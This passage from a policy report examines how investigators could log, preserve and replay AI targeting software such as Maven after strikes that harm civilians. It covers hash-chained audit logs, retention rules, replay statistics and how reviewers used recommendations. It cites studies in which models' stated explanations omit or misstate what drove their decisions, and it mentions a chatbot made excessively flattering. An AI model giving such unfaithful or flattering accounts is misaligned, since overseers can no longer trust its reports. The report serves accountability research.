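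The record should include a copy of the database entry rather than a link, because the entry may change. If a wrong entry is corrected after a strike like Minab, as it should be, an investigator who followed a link would find an accurate description of a school. The record should also list the sources that the software could search. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a framework for investigating failures of civilian AI systems, counts information that a system could not reach as a possible cause of harm. The analyst's 2019 note on Minab may be an example.

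An entry needs the date of its imagery as well as the date of its latest review. At Minab, the review date could have made old information look current, and the imagery date would have been the more useful warning.

Settings can matter as much as the model. Software often hides detections below a confidence cut-off. If a vision model gave "ambulance" a score of 45 percent outside the warehouse and the cut-off was 50 percent, nobody would have seen the label, and investigators could discover it only from the saved output and setting. For language models, Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and the random seed, because investigators need both to reproduce an answer. They want companies to keep any reasoning the model wrote out before answering, though they warn that it does not always match how the model reached its answer.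 An investigator should treat this reasoning as a lead and look for confirmation elsewhere.

The records should show what appeared on the operator's screen separately from what the software produced, because the operator may have seen only part of the output. For example, the date of a target entry might be visible only after a click, and the operator may not have clicked. Every program should also use the same clock, since a one-minute difference between two systems could make it falsely appear that a commander approved a target before a warning arrived.

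### Making tampering visible

The people who keep a strike record may be the ones whose decisions it documents, so investigators need a way to tell if anyone has altered it. One method uses hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same code. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

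*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes such a log and includes a small working version. The first entry has nothing before it, so it carries the word GENESIS in place of a previous entry's code. The example below shows how the method would apply to the warehouse, using invented four-character codes (real ones have 64 characters).

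| Entry | What happened | Hash of the entry before | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02. The software ranks the warehouse third of 40 targets and warns that its database entry is seven years old | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14:31. The operator dismisses the warning | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | 09:22:10. The commander approves the strike | b04a | 51f9 |

After the strike, someone changes entry 2 to read "the operator sends the warning to an analyst". A checking program recomputes the hash of the new text and gets e3d7, which does not match the recorded hash, b04a. If the forger replaces that hash too, entry 3 still contains b04a, and the program reports a break there. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute entry 3 and every later entry.

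A computer can recompute the whole chain in seconds after someone alters an entry, so the chain protects the log only if copies of its hashes are kept where a forger can't reach them. If the command sent its latest hash to the inspector general every hour, a rewritten chain would not match the hash on file. The outside copy would also show whether someone had cut entries off the end of the log, which the chain alone does not reveal. Sending the hash discloses nothing about the strike. Ojewale and colleagues suggest similar safeguards, such as an external timestamping service or a ledger run by a neutral party.

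Video is too large for the log itself, but an entry can hold the video file's hash, so that nobody can swap the footage unnoticed. The method cannot detect an entry that was false when someone wrote it, or an event the software never logged. Ojewale and colleagues point out that a log establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. Entry 2 proves that the operator dismissed the warning at 09:14, but the commander might have known about the building's age from another source.

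### Flight recorders, cars and the EU AI Act

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, and both run on every flight. The voice recorder in most US airliners keeps only the last two hours. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody cut the recorder's power in time after landing, and it recorded over the emergency. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25 hours. A targeting log that deletes old files on a schedule can lose evidence the same way. Militaries might also be attracted to the US law that bars the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates crashes, from publicly releasing cockpit sound. Investigators can still use the recording and publish a transcript, but pilots' last words aren't broadcast.

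UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves in their lane, requires a log of when the system took control, when it asked the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. A strike investigator needs much the same information about the software and its operator. The older event data recorder in cars is a worse model for strikes. It saves speed, braking and seat-belt use for the few seconds around a crash, and locks the data if the airbag deploys. A strike has no such trigger, because no sensor registers that the dead were civilians. The decisions that matter may also have begun weeks earlier.

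The EU AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to log events automatically. Ojewale and colleagues describe the purpose as letting regulators verify that a system operated as intended. Companies and users generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces in a crowd, the logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The first half of a strike record would need much the same information about a building. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require armies using such systems to keep the records it requires from police forces that match faces with a watch list.

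### Retention and the freeze order

Strike records need to last for years, because so far requests for them have often come that late. Africa Command re-examined the 2018 El Burr strike in 2025, and Maven's part in the 2019 Barisha raid became public in 2026. The EU AI Act's six-month retention period would have been too short in both cases. Ten years would have covered both with some margin, and seems a reasonable minimum for every strike, whether or not anyone has reported harm. Recommendations that nobody acted on could be deleted after about a year. Until then they would still be useful to investigators, because a model's mistakes are easier to recognise next to its other outputs.

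The US rules are vaguer. Under the Department of Defense instruction on civilian harm, commands must archive data on strikes "to the greatest extent practicable", soon enough and in a form to support assessments. Finished reports go into the department's general records system. The instruction does not set a number of years for keeping records.

Its main weakness is the timing of the freeze order, an instruction to stop deleting or changing anything connected with a strike. Assessors have to preserve evidence if there are credible signs of a crime, but a strike on a clinic because of an old database entry would not usually look like a crime at first, and the logs might be gone by the time it did. The order should go out as soon as a report of harm arrives, before the initial review. Most of these reports will come to nothing, but freezing a file for a few months is a small burden.

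The preservation order would have to cover the strike's own file, the database entry's change history, the chat messages between targeting staff, and the records of other strikes that used the same model or entry. It must also cover the model itself, because a replay requires the same version. Preserving these records should not delay corrections, since staff can copy a wrong entry, preserve the copy and correct the live version the same day.

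The choice of custodian matters because units have lost records before, and the data platform that might have held everything centrally is no longer funded. Each combatant command could keep the full records, with a second copy outside the chain of command that ordered the strike. The officer who issues the freeze order should also sit outside that chain. The inspector general's office would be a natural place for both the second copy and this officer, though it would need staff who can run a large archive.

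### Records that contractors hold

Some of the evidence may belong to Palantir or to the companies that supply Maven's models. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites reports that the US military used Claude in the Iran war and in Operation Absolute Resolve, the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president.

Commercial record-keeping would not meet an investigator's needs. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Military contracts may have very different terms, and software on a classified network may send nothing back to its maker. If so, only the military can keep the record, and a contract that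 leaves the job to the supplier would produce no record.

The contract should therefore specify which records each party must keep. It should require the company to hand over its hidden instructions, give notice of each new model version and comply with a freeze order within a day. These duties need to continue after the contract ends. Now that the Pentagon has moved to replace Claude in Maven, investigators of a February strike might need help from a company that no longer has much reason to offer it.

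In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), and a department with the bargaining power to demand this can also demand logs. Companies may still object that a ranking method is a trade secret. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed in its fiscal 2027 defence bill that contractors be required to justify restrictions on technical data, which would strengthen the government's position. Ojewale and colleagues also offer a partial answer, in which a company publishes a signed reference to a log entry, with its hash and the model version, and keeps the contents private. Investigators could then ask for a particular entry and verify that the company had not changed it.

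### What US policy says about traceable AI

One of the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that staff should understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The principle concerns how the department builds and fields a system, so a program could satisfy it with excellent design documents and still delete everything the system produced on the day of a strike.

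Congress's auditor reported in October 2026 that officials on Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow even the department's general guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The auditor surveyed projects that included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

The main binding policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapon systems. It requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon behaves unexpectedly, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Maven does not release weapons, so it falls largely outside the directive. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That paper argues that software that selects targets should itself count as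 a weapon system. If the new version adopted that view, Maven would come under the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, fears that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or weaken human judgement, and wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how he would prevent this.

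Several bills in Congress go further. S. 4682, a Senate bill, would require systems to keep data on target selection, "decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after the attack. Of these texts, it comes closest to requiring a strike record. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar but shorter clause into its annual defence bill in June, though Liang thought its passage through the full Congress was uncertain.

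The Senate text is weakest in its scope. Much of the committee's text came from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced. Their bill does not require strike records to be kept. It repeats the part of the "traceable" principle about understanding the technology but omits the part about auditing it. It also exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which would probably include Maven.

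The House version covers AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, so it would reach decision-support systems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a Hudson Institute analyst says the military relied heavily on such software to plan strikes on Iran and would now need some kind of governance for it. But according to Liang, the House text largely leaves the details to the Pentagon. A law that combined the House's scope with the record-keeping clause in S. 4682 would cover most of what an investigator needs.

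### The storage sum

A rough calculation suggests that storing all this data is practical. Thirty minutes of video at 5 megabits a second comes to 9,000 megabits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. The rest of a record is mostly text and still images, so each record would total about 1.2 gigabytes. If the software made 10,000 recommendations a day, the records would take up about 12 terabytes a day. Over the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, that would come to about 450 terabytes, which would fit on nineteen 24-terabyte hard drives.

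The assumptions are open to dispute. At the NGA director's figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour, around the clock, the total would be about 1,100 terabytes, and sharper video could multiply that. But even ten times the original estimate would fit on about 190 drives in a single server rack. Many recommendations would also share footage, which the military would need to store only once.

The records worth keeping for ten years are much smaller. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in those 38 days, and at 1.2 gigabytes per target, the records would fit on one drive. Moving the data is harder than storing it, since 12 terabytes a day would fill a 1.1-gigabit-per-second link around the clock. A ship or a forward headquarters may not have that much bandwidth to spare, so it should save its records locally and send the hashes immediately.

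### The stronger objections

Classification makes strike records hard to access more than hard to store, because the data already sits on classified networks. Very few people are allowed to see all the material that a complete strike record would contain, and an investigating officer could wait months for permission to open it. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an October Pentagon memo attributed "dysfunction" to outdated classification procedures. Ojewale and colleagues propose a log that contains hashes and redacted summaries and points to fuller files under tighter control. An officer could use such a log to establish the sequence of events and then request the two or three files that matter.

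Protecting intelligence sources is harder. If the recommendation drew on an informant's report, every extra copy of that report adds some risk to the informant. An allied service that supplied the information might also forbid copying. The strike record could then hold only the report's number, date and hash, while the agency that produced the report keeps the text under the same freeze order. Investigators couldn't fully reconstruct the recommendation without that agency's cooperation. This matters most when a language model summarised the report, because investigators would need the original to see that the summary had left out, for example, a line about a clinic.

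The security objection is probably the strongest of the four. An archive of everything a targeting system got wrong would be far more useful to an enemy than a list of AI-assisted strikes, because it would reveal which warnings operators tend to ignore and who those operators are. Moving older records offline, encrypting each strike's records separately and logging every person who opens a file would reduce the danger but not remove it. But the military already accepts a similar risk by running Maven on a network, where an intruder could attack the live system. It also needs a list of the software's errors if it means to correct them.

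The last objection is legal exposure, which officials are less likely to raise in public. A record that an operator dismissed a warning in four seconds could end a career or support a prosecution. Staff who know this may click through every screen slowly to make the log look better, or settle doubts by telephone to keep them out of it. Some protection for staff would help, perhaps limits on releasing the records like those that apply to cockpit recordings. Staff also have a reason to want the record, because it can clear them by showing that no warning was on the screen when they approved a target.

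The military cannot rely on missing records to protect it, since the UN mission inferred recklessness at Minab without seeing what was on anyone's screen. But the department sets its own retention schedules and could be embarrassed by the records, so a duty to keep them would be safer in a statute than in an instruction that the Army has already proposed to scrap.

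## Replaying the model

If the strike record is complete, investigators can replay the model by loading the same version, giving it the saved inputs and seeing what it recommends. This can come close to recreating the original conditions, whereas an officer who now knows that the warehouse held a clinic cannot make the decision again without that knowledge. Replay cannot establish whether people would have struck the target without the recommendation, but it can settle questions about the software that interviews cannot.

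### What a replay can prove

The answer depends on how investigators run it.

| Kind of replay | What investigators do | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Run the saved version once on the saved inputs and compare the result with the original output, detail by detail | The record holds everything the software needed to produce the recommendation | How the software behaves when conditions differ slightly |
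| Statistical | Run the same inputs many times and count how often the recommendation appears | Whether the recommendation was typical of the software or a rare output | Why it appeared |
| Counterfactual | Change one input, run again many times and compare the two rates | The recommendation depended on that input | Who was responsible for the input, and whether anyone relied on the output |

A failed exact replay is hard to interpret because an altered record, a missing setting and ordinary random variation would all look the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should decide which kind of match their claim needs, then measure how closely the replay achieves it. They call the measured rate of agreement a replay certificate. They write about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps,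 but a strike investigator needs the same measurement.

### Reconstructing a recommendation

Investigators start by restoring the version of the software that made the recommendation, including any emergency fixes and the switches that turn a feature on for only some users. Ojewale and colleagues observe that organisations often cannot tell which version was live when something went wrong, because the details are spread across separate logs, configuration files and email threads.

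Small changes like these can matter a great deal. Ezell and colleagues describe how a change to the hidden instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. An investigator who ran the same model without those instructions would probably have found nothing wrong. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that a combination of changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had caused the problem.

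Next, investigators load the saved inputs and disconnect the software from live sources, so that it reads the saved database entry and not today's.

Before replaying the disputed recommendation, investigators should test the set-up on other recommendations logged the same day. They could replay 50 of them and count how many match the original outputs. They need to compare against the originals because replays can agree with each other and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, restored several copies of each, and ran the same fixed program from every copy. When the tools failed 5 percent of the time, the copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases but differed from the original run in nine. When the tools failed 20 percent of the time, the copies differed from the original in 20 cases. The saved files had left out the random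 number generator's state. Once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original.

The investigators also have to define in advance what counts as a match. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing AI agents. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed text, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of that gap came from the expiry codes of login tokens, and it shrank from 26 runs to four when they ignored the printed text and compared only the databases and test results. In a strike inquiry, a replay that recommends the same building in different words should normally count as a match.

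Investigators then run the model repeatedly, perhaps 200 times on the original inputs and 200 times with one input changed. Everything else before the recommendation should stay fixed, because a rerun of the whole task may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how agents manage what they read, gives this reason for editing only what the model sees at the moment of decision.

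A control is also necessary, because a second attempt can turn out differently even if nobody changes anything. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether models could diagnose the failures of other AI agents in simulated office work. They compared each proposed fix with a placebo, a replay of the agent's original action. Of 78 failures that had recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts, they discarded 16 because the placebo alone led to success more than a fifth of the time. Without a placebo, an investigator could have credited some of those successes to the fix.

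Editing a model's input can change its output even when the edit is irrelevant. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small language models to choose between candidates and added irrelevant sentences to the candidates' descriptions. The same sentence shifted the choice more when it was added to the description of a candidate the model had explicitly rejected than to that of one it had not mentioned. Investigators who replay a model with a corrected database entry should therefore also test an irrelevant edit of the same length, such as a different roof colour.

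The corrected entry should contain only what the military could have known at the time. At Minab that would still include the wall beside the school, which had stood for about a decade.

A bad recommendation can also depend on two conditions together. For example, the software might propose the warehouse only when the database entry is outdated and a confidence cut-off hides the ambulance outside. Fixing either condition removes the recommendation, so each seems responsible for all of it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows that adding these effects together counts the same failure twice, and offers a method that averages each condition's effect over every combination. In a simulated failure that needed two mistakes, the method gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. An inquiry usually doesn't need this method, because it can run all four combinations and report both conditions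 as contributing factors.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model's answers to the same prompt usually vary by design, because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, favoring more likely ones. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token, and reusing the saved random seed repeats the same random choices.

Neither step guarantees an identical answer. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main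 reason that answers vary at temperature zero. The lab asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same.

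*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a saved seed removes the variation from sampling but not the variation from batching. An investigator replaying a recommendation from the first day of the Iran campaign would therefore need to know what else the server was processing when it produced the recommendation, and few logs are likely to show this.

Servers also reuse calculations from earlier requests that began with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 multi-step tasks at temperature zero, with one request at a time. Repeated runs were identical in all ten set-ups when reuse was off. Turning it on changed the course of 36 to 91 percent of tasks, depending on the set-up. The results became repeatable again once the researchers restored what the server had stored. On a separate set of mathematics problems, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong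 and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. That stable accuracy is less reassuring to an investigator, who has to explain one answer, than to someone choosing a model.

Hardware adds more variation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. At a common 16-bit precision, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. At 32-bit precision, its accuracy did not vary. If a ship's server produced the recommendation, investigators should avoid replaying it in a large data centre with different chips.

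Software that gives identical answers every time exists, but it is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a standard server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests, and the improved repeatable version took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns explain why engineers mostly use repeatable serving for debugging and verification. A military could reasonably accept the delay for planned strikes, where a few extra seconds hardly matter, but it would have to adopt the repeatable software before the strike. If investigators switch to it afterwards, they will get the same answer each time, but it may not be the answer the operator saw.

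### Detection, ranking and language

Exact replay works best for detection models, which label objects in images. These models normally involve no randomness, so the same version should give the same label to the same frame. Investigators need the frame as the model received it, because compression or resizing can change the score and push a borderline label below the confidence cut-off. If the software tracks objects through video, the replay also has to begin well before the disputed frame. For a counterfactual replay, investigators can digitally cover the vehicle. If the model still detects a launcher, it was responding to something else in the scene.

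Replaying one image does not show how often the model makes that mistake. To find out, investigators need to test the model on many images with known contents. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The models have changed since then, so these rates are not evidence about a strike in 2026. They also leave out how often Maven mistook civilian vehicles for military ones, which matters more for civilian harm. If an area contains ten tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, a model that finds 60 percent of the tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilian vehicles would correctly report six tanks but also report 20 civilian vehicles as tanks. Most of its detections would be wrong.

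Ranking software is often as repeatable as a vision model, but a target's rank depends on the whole list. In an invented example, the software scores targets from 0 to 1 on priority, confidence in the intelligence and ease of attack, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The warehouse scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so its total is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.81. If the software had lowered the confidence score to 0.2 because the imagery was old, the total would have been 0.63. Whether that would have moved the warehouse out of the top ten depends on the other targets' scores, so investigators need all of them. They also need the aircraft positions, fuel levels and weather data that the software used. If the ranking learns from operators' past choices, they need its state on that day too.

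Language models generally require statistical replay. Their wording varies from run to run, so investigators should write down what counts as the same recommendation before the first run, for example "proposes the warehouse as a target". The people who count the results should not know which runs used the corrected record. If the disputed output was a summary, they can count how often it leaves out the line about the clinic.

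When these programs pass outputs to one another, investigators should replay each one on its own saved inputs before running the whole chain. Otherwise, variation in the language model's output could hide a repeatable error in the detection model.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. In this version of the warehouse case, a language model that reads database entries and intelligence reports proposed the site when the site's database entry was out of date. The investigators restore the model and replay its other recommendations from the same day, and nearly all the results match the logs.

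The investigators then run the disputed case 200 times with the outdated record, and the model recommends the site in 184 runs, or 92 percent. With the record corrected and everything else the same, it recommends the site in 6 of 200 runs, or 3 percent. The difference is 89 percentage points. Since 200 runs give only an estimate, they also report a 95 percent interval of about 83 to 92 points.

They can also estimate what share of the recommendations was due to the outdated record:

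(0.92 − 0.03) / 0.92 ≈ 0.97

This gives about 97 percent, assuming that correcting the record never prompts a recommendation that the outdated record would not have produced. That assumption could fail, for instance if the model trusts a corrected entry more because its date is recent. The true share would then be higher than 97 percent, because fewer of the original 184 recommendations would have survived the correction. The estimate is therefore a minimum, apart from the uncertainty due to the limited number of runs.

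The six remaining recommendations are a separate fault. Even with an accurate record, the model proposed a known clinic about once in every 33 runs, so correcting the database would not be enough.

If none of the 200 runs reproduces the logged recommendation, its rate is probably below 1.5 percent, because an output with that rate would appear at least once in 200 runs about 95 percent of the time. The quick formula for this limit is three divided by the number of runs. The recommendation may have been a rare output, which would not be surprising from a system that makes thousands of recommendations a day, or the replay may lack something that the original had. An incomplete replay is less likely if the same set-up has just reproduced nearly all the other recommendations in the test on known cases.

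Researchers already use this method on real models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Google's Gemma model misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would return. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about one or two dollars. Computing should therefore be a minor part of the cost of any strike inquiry that replays a model.

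### Asking the model why

A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and recent experiments show that the explanation can differ greatly from the actual cause. This limits what investigators can learn by asking the model why it recommended the warehouse, even though asking would be quicker than replaying the model and would probably produce a fluent answer.

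A model's explanation often omits what changed its decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether four models from OpenAI and Anthropic would check safety evidence before launching a product. In cases selected for being borderline, changing how the prompt presented the evidence, without adding information about the risk, reversed 48 to 80 percent of decisions, depending on the model. Only 20 to 68 percent of the explanations mentioned the change. The explanations also stressed factors that had little effect. When Tafveez raised the stated probability of a problem, over 90 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations mentioned it, but the decision changed in only 30 percent of cases. A targeting model's explanation could similarly cite a site's strategic value when the wording of an old database entry had changed its recommendation.

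Some explanations are false. In about 32 percent of the specific rejections that Rastogi examined, the model's output wrongly listed a fact as missing from a candidate's description. Rastogi tested small open models, and larger ones may do better.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can reveal more than the answer does. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models acknowledged using hints they had been given. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Other models acknowledged hints in their answers more often, including Qwen3.5-27B, which did so in about 80 percent of them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases. But reasoning can also leave hints out. The same paper cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models disclosed some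 types of hint as little as 25 percent of the time.

An investigator cannot fix this by asking the model again, because its explanation can change from one run to the next even when the input does not, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. Models also do not seem to have special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes equally well. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped an AI agent predict the effect of an edit better than reading the transcript alone.

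*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that every tested model's explanations helped other models predict that model's behaviour, and that the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So explanations are worth collecting as a source of hypotheses. Other models can suggest hypotheses too. In Canale and Soulis' tests, the highest-scoring of 13 models proposed single changes that raised the failed agents' success rate by 51 points more than the placebo did. Investigators could ask several models which input to change first, then run the replay to test their answers.

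### When the model is no longer available

Investigators can replay a model only if it still runs. If a company hosts a model on its own servers and retires it, nobody outside the company can replay it. Even if the military has a copy on a classified network, a new version may overwrite it, or the licence may end.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how quickly a model can be withdrawn from military use. Hegseth had demanded that suppliers accept any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The strike on the school in Minab came the next day, when Claude was reportedly proposing targets inside Maven. Anthropic sued in March. The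 six months would have ended in late August, while the findings of the Minab inquiry were still unpublished. The Pentagon does not appear to have disclosed whether it kept a copy of the model that investigators could run.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It is unclear whether the promise covers versions made only for government customers. Besides the weights, a replay needs the serving software, the hidden instructions and the parts of Maven that chose what to show the model.

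The best solution is for the contract to require the supplier to deposit a sealed copy of the whole system before the military starts using it. The inspector general could hold this copy alongside the second copy of the strike records and open it only for an investigation. Suppliers will object that the weights are their most valuable property and that every extra copy could leak. But the military already has to protect the copy it uses for targeting, so a second one under the same security would probably add only a little risk.

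If a supplier refuses, it could run the replays itself under supervision. That evidence is weaker because the supplier has an interest in the result, and a company suing the Pentagon has an additional interest. To reduce this problem, investigators could mix the disputed case with many ordinary ones, not tell the supplier which is which, and check the replays of the ordinary ones against the logs.

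Before it switches a model off, the military should also replay every recommendation behind a strike with an unresolved report of harm, both with the original inputs and with the most likely errors corrected. At 400 runs per strike, this would be a small job. It is no substitute for keeping the model, because investigators may later think of new questions, and a report like the one about El Burr can arrive years later.

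If the original model is gone, investigators can still test a similar one. If a later version recommends the warehouse from the outdated record but not from the corrected one, the outdated record plausibly misled the original model too, but the two versions may differ in exactly the behaviour that matters. The original model's logs may offer better evidence. If it recommended dozens of other sites with equally old records, and rarely recommended sites whose records had been updated, that would suggest outdated records influenced its recommendations, although other differences between the sites might explain the pattern.

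## Establishing how people used the recommendation

A replay can show why the software proposed the warehouse, but not whether anyone relied on the proposal. The reviewers may have checked it against the intelligence and agreed, or approved it without reading anything else. To find out, investigators need to know what people saw, how long they spent on it, whether they could reject the proposal, and how they usually treated the software's output.

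### What each person saw

Investigators should use the strike record to reconstruct what each person who handled the target saw or heard, because this may have differed from person to person. The reviewer might have had the full file open while the commander saw one line in a list or heard a summary by telephone.

The click history is most useful for showing what someone did not do. A reviewer may have opened an intelligence file without reading it, but a file they never opened can't have informed the approval unless they had read it earlier or on another system.

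### How much time people had

Timestamps show only the maximum time a reviewer could have spent on a target, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Without timestamps, investigators can still estimate the time available per target from the staff list and the number of targets.

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and the Maven cell in the Army's exercises has 20 people. If 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift to clear that many targets in a day, they would have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes per target. If two reviewers had to sign for each target, each would have 7.2 minutes per target. Briefings, meals and computer trouble might take a quarter of the shift, leaving 10.8 minutes, or 5.4 with two signatures.

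Investigators can also calculate how many reviewers were needed. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work, or 42 reviewers each working a 12-hour shift. If two reviewers must check and sign off on each target, 84 are needed. A commander who assigned 20 had in effect decided that most checks would be short, so it would be unfair to treat each short check as the reviewer's own lapse.

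Average review time can overstate or understate how closely people examined a particular target. Reviewers may have spent an hour on a difficult target and one minute on each of the rest. Staff may also have studied a fixed site for days before the war, which an average from the day of the strike would miss. Investigators should add up the time spent on the target at every stage, but leave out any time spent before the facts in the file changed.

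### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claims about review time concern Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to the Israeli magazine +972, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) reproduces a passage in which an unnamed source told the magazine's reporter, Yuval Abraham, that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. According to the article, this happened even though the system was known to make errors in about 10 percent of cases.

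The Israeli military (IDF) denied this in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that information systems are "merely tools for analysts". It added that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that a strike would be lawful. It told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives.

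The two accounts conflict more over what Lavender is than over how people used it. The army describes what it ordered analysts to do, while the source describes what they did, so both could be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible, and says the important issue is whether anyone analysed and vetted the names after the machine's initial screening. Another Israeli intelligence officer reportedly said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all" (The Conversation, *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*).

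Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider the early reports that analysts approved names within seconds probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence level that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, responsibility moves from the analysts to the people who set the rules. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems. If the army recorded when analysts opened and approved each name, those times would probably settle most of the dispute.

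### Past acceptance rates

People should usually accept the output of a good system, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that reviewers were careless. The rate becomes informative when investigators compare it with the system's error rate. If software proposes 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 20, then at least 80 errors got through even if every rejection was correct.

To establish how people used the recommendations, investigators need an independent error rate from an audit of a random sample of past recommendations. They should also compare acceptance rates on busy and quiet days, and with and without a warning. If reviewers accepted 98 percent of targets both with and without a warning, the warning probably had little effect on them. Logs can overstate acceptance, because a reviewer who doubts a target may phone a colleague and have it removed before anyone records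 a rejection.

### Who could refuse

A reviewer's approval is weak evidence of judgement if refusing was impractical. Investigators should establish who had the authority to stop the strike, whether rejecting a recommendation took more work than approving it, and what had happened to people who refused before. They also need to know what the system would have done if nobody had acted.

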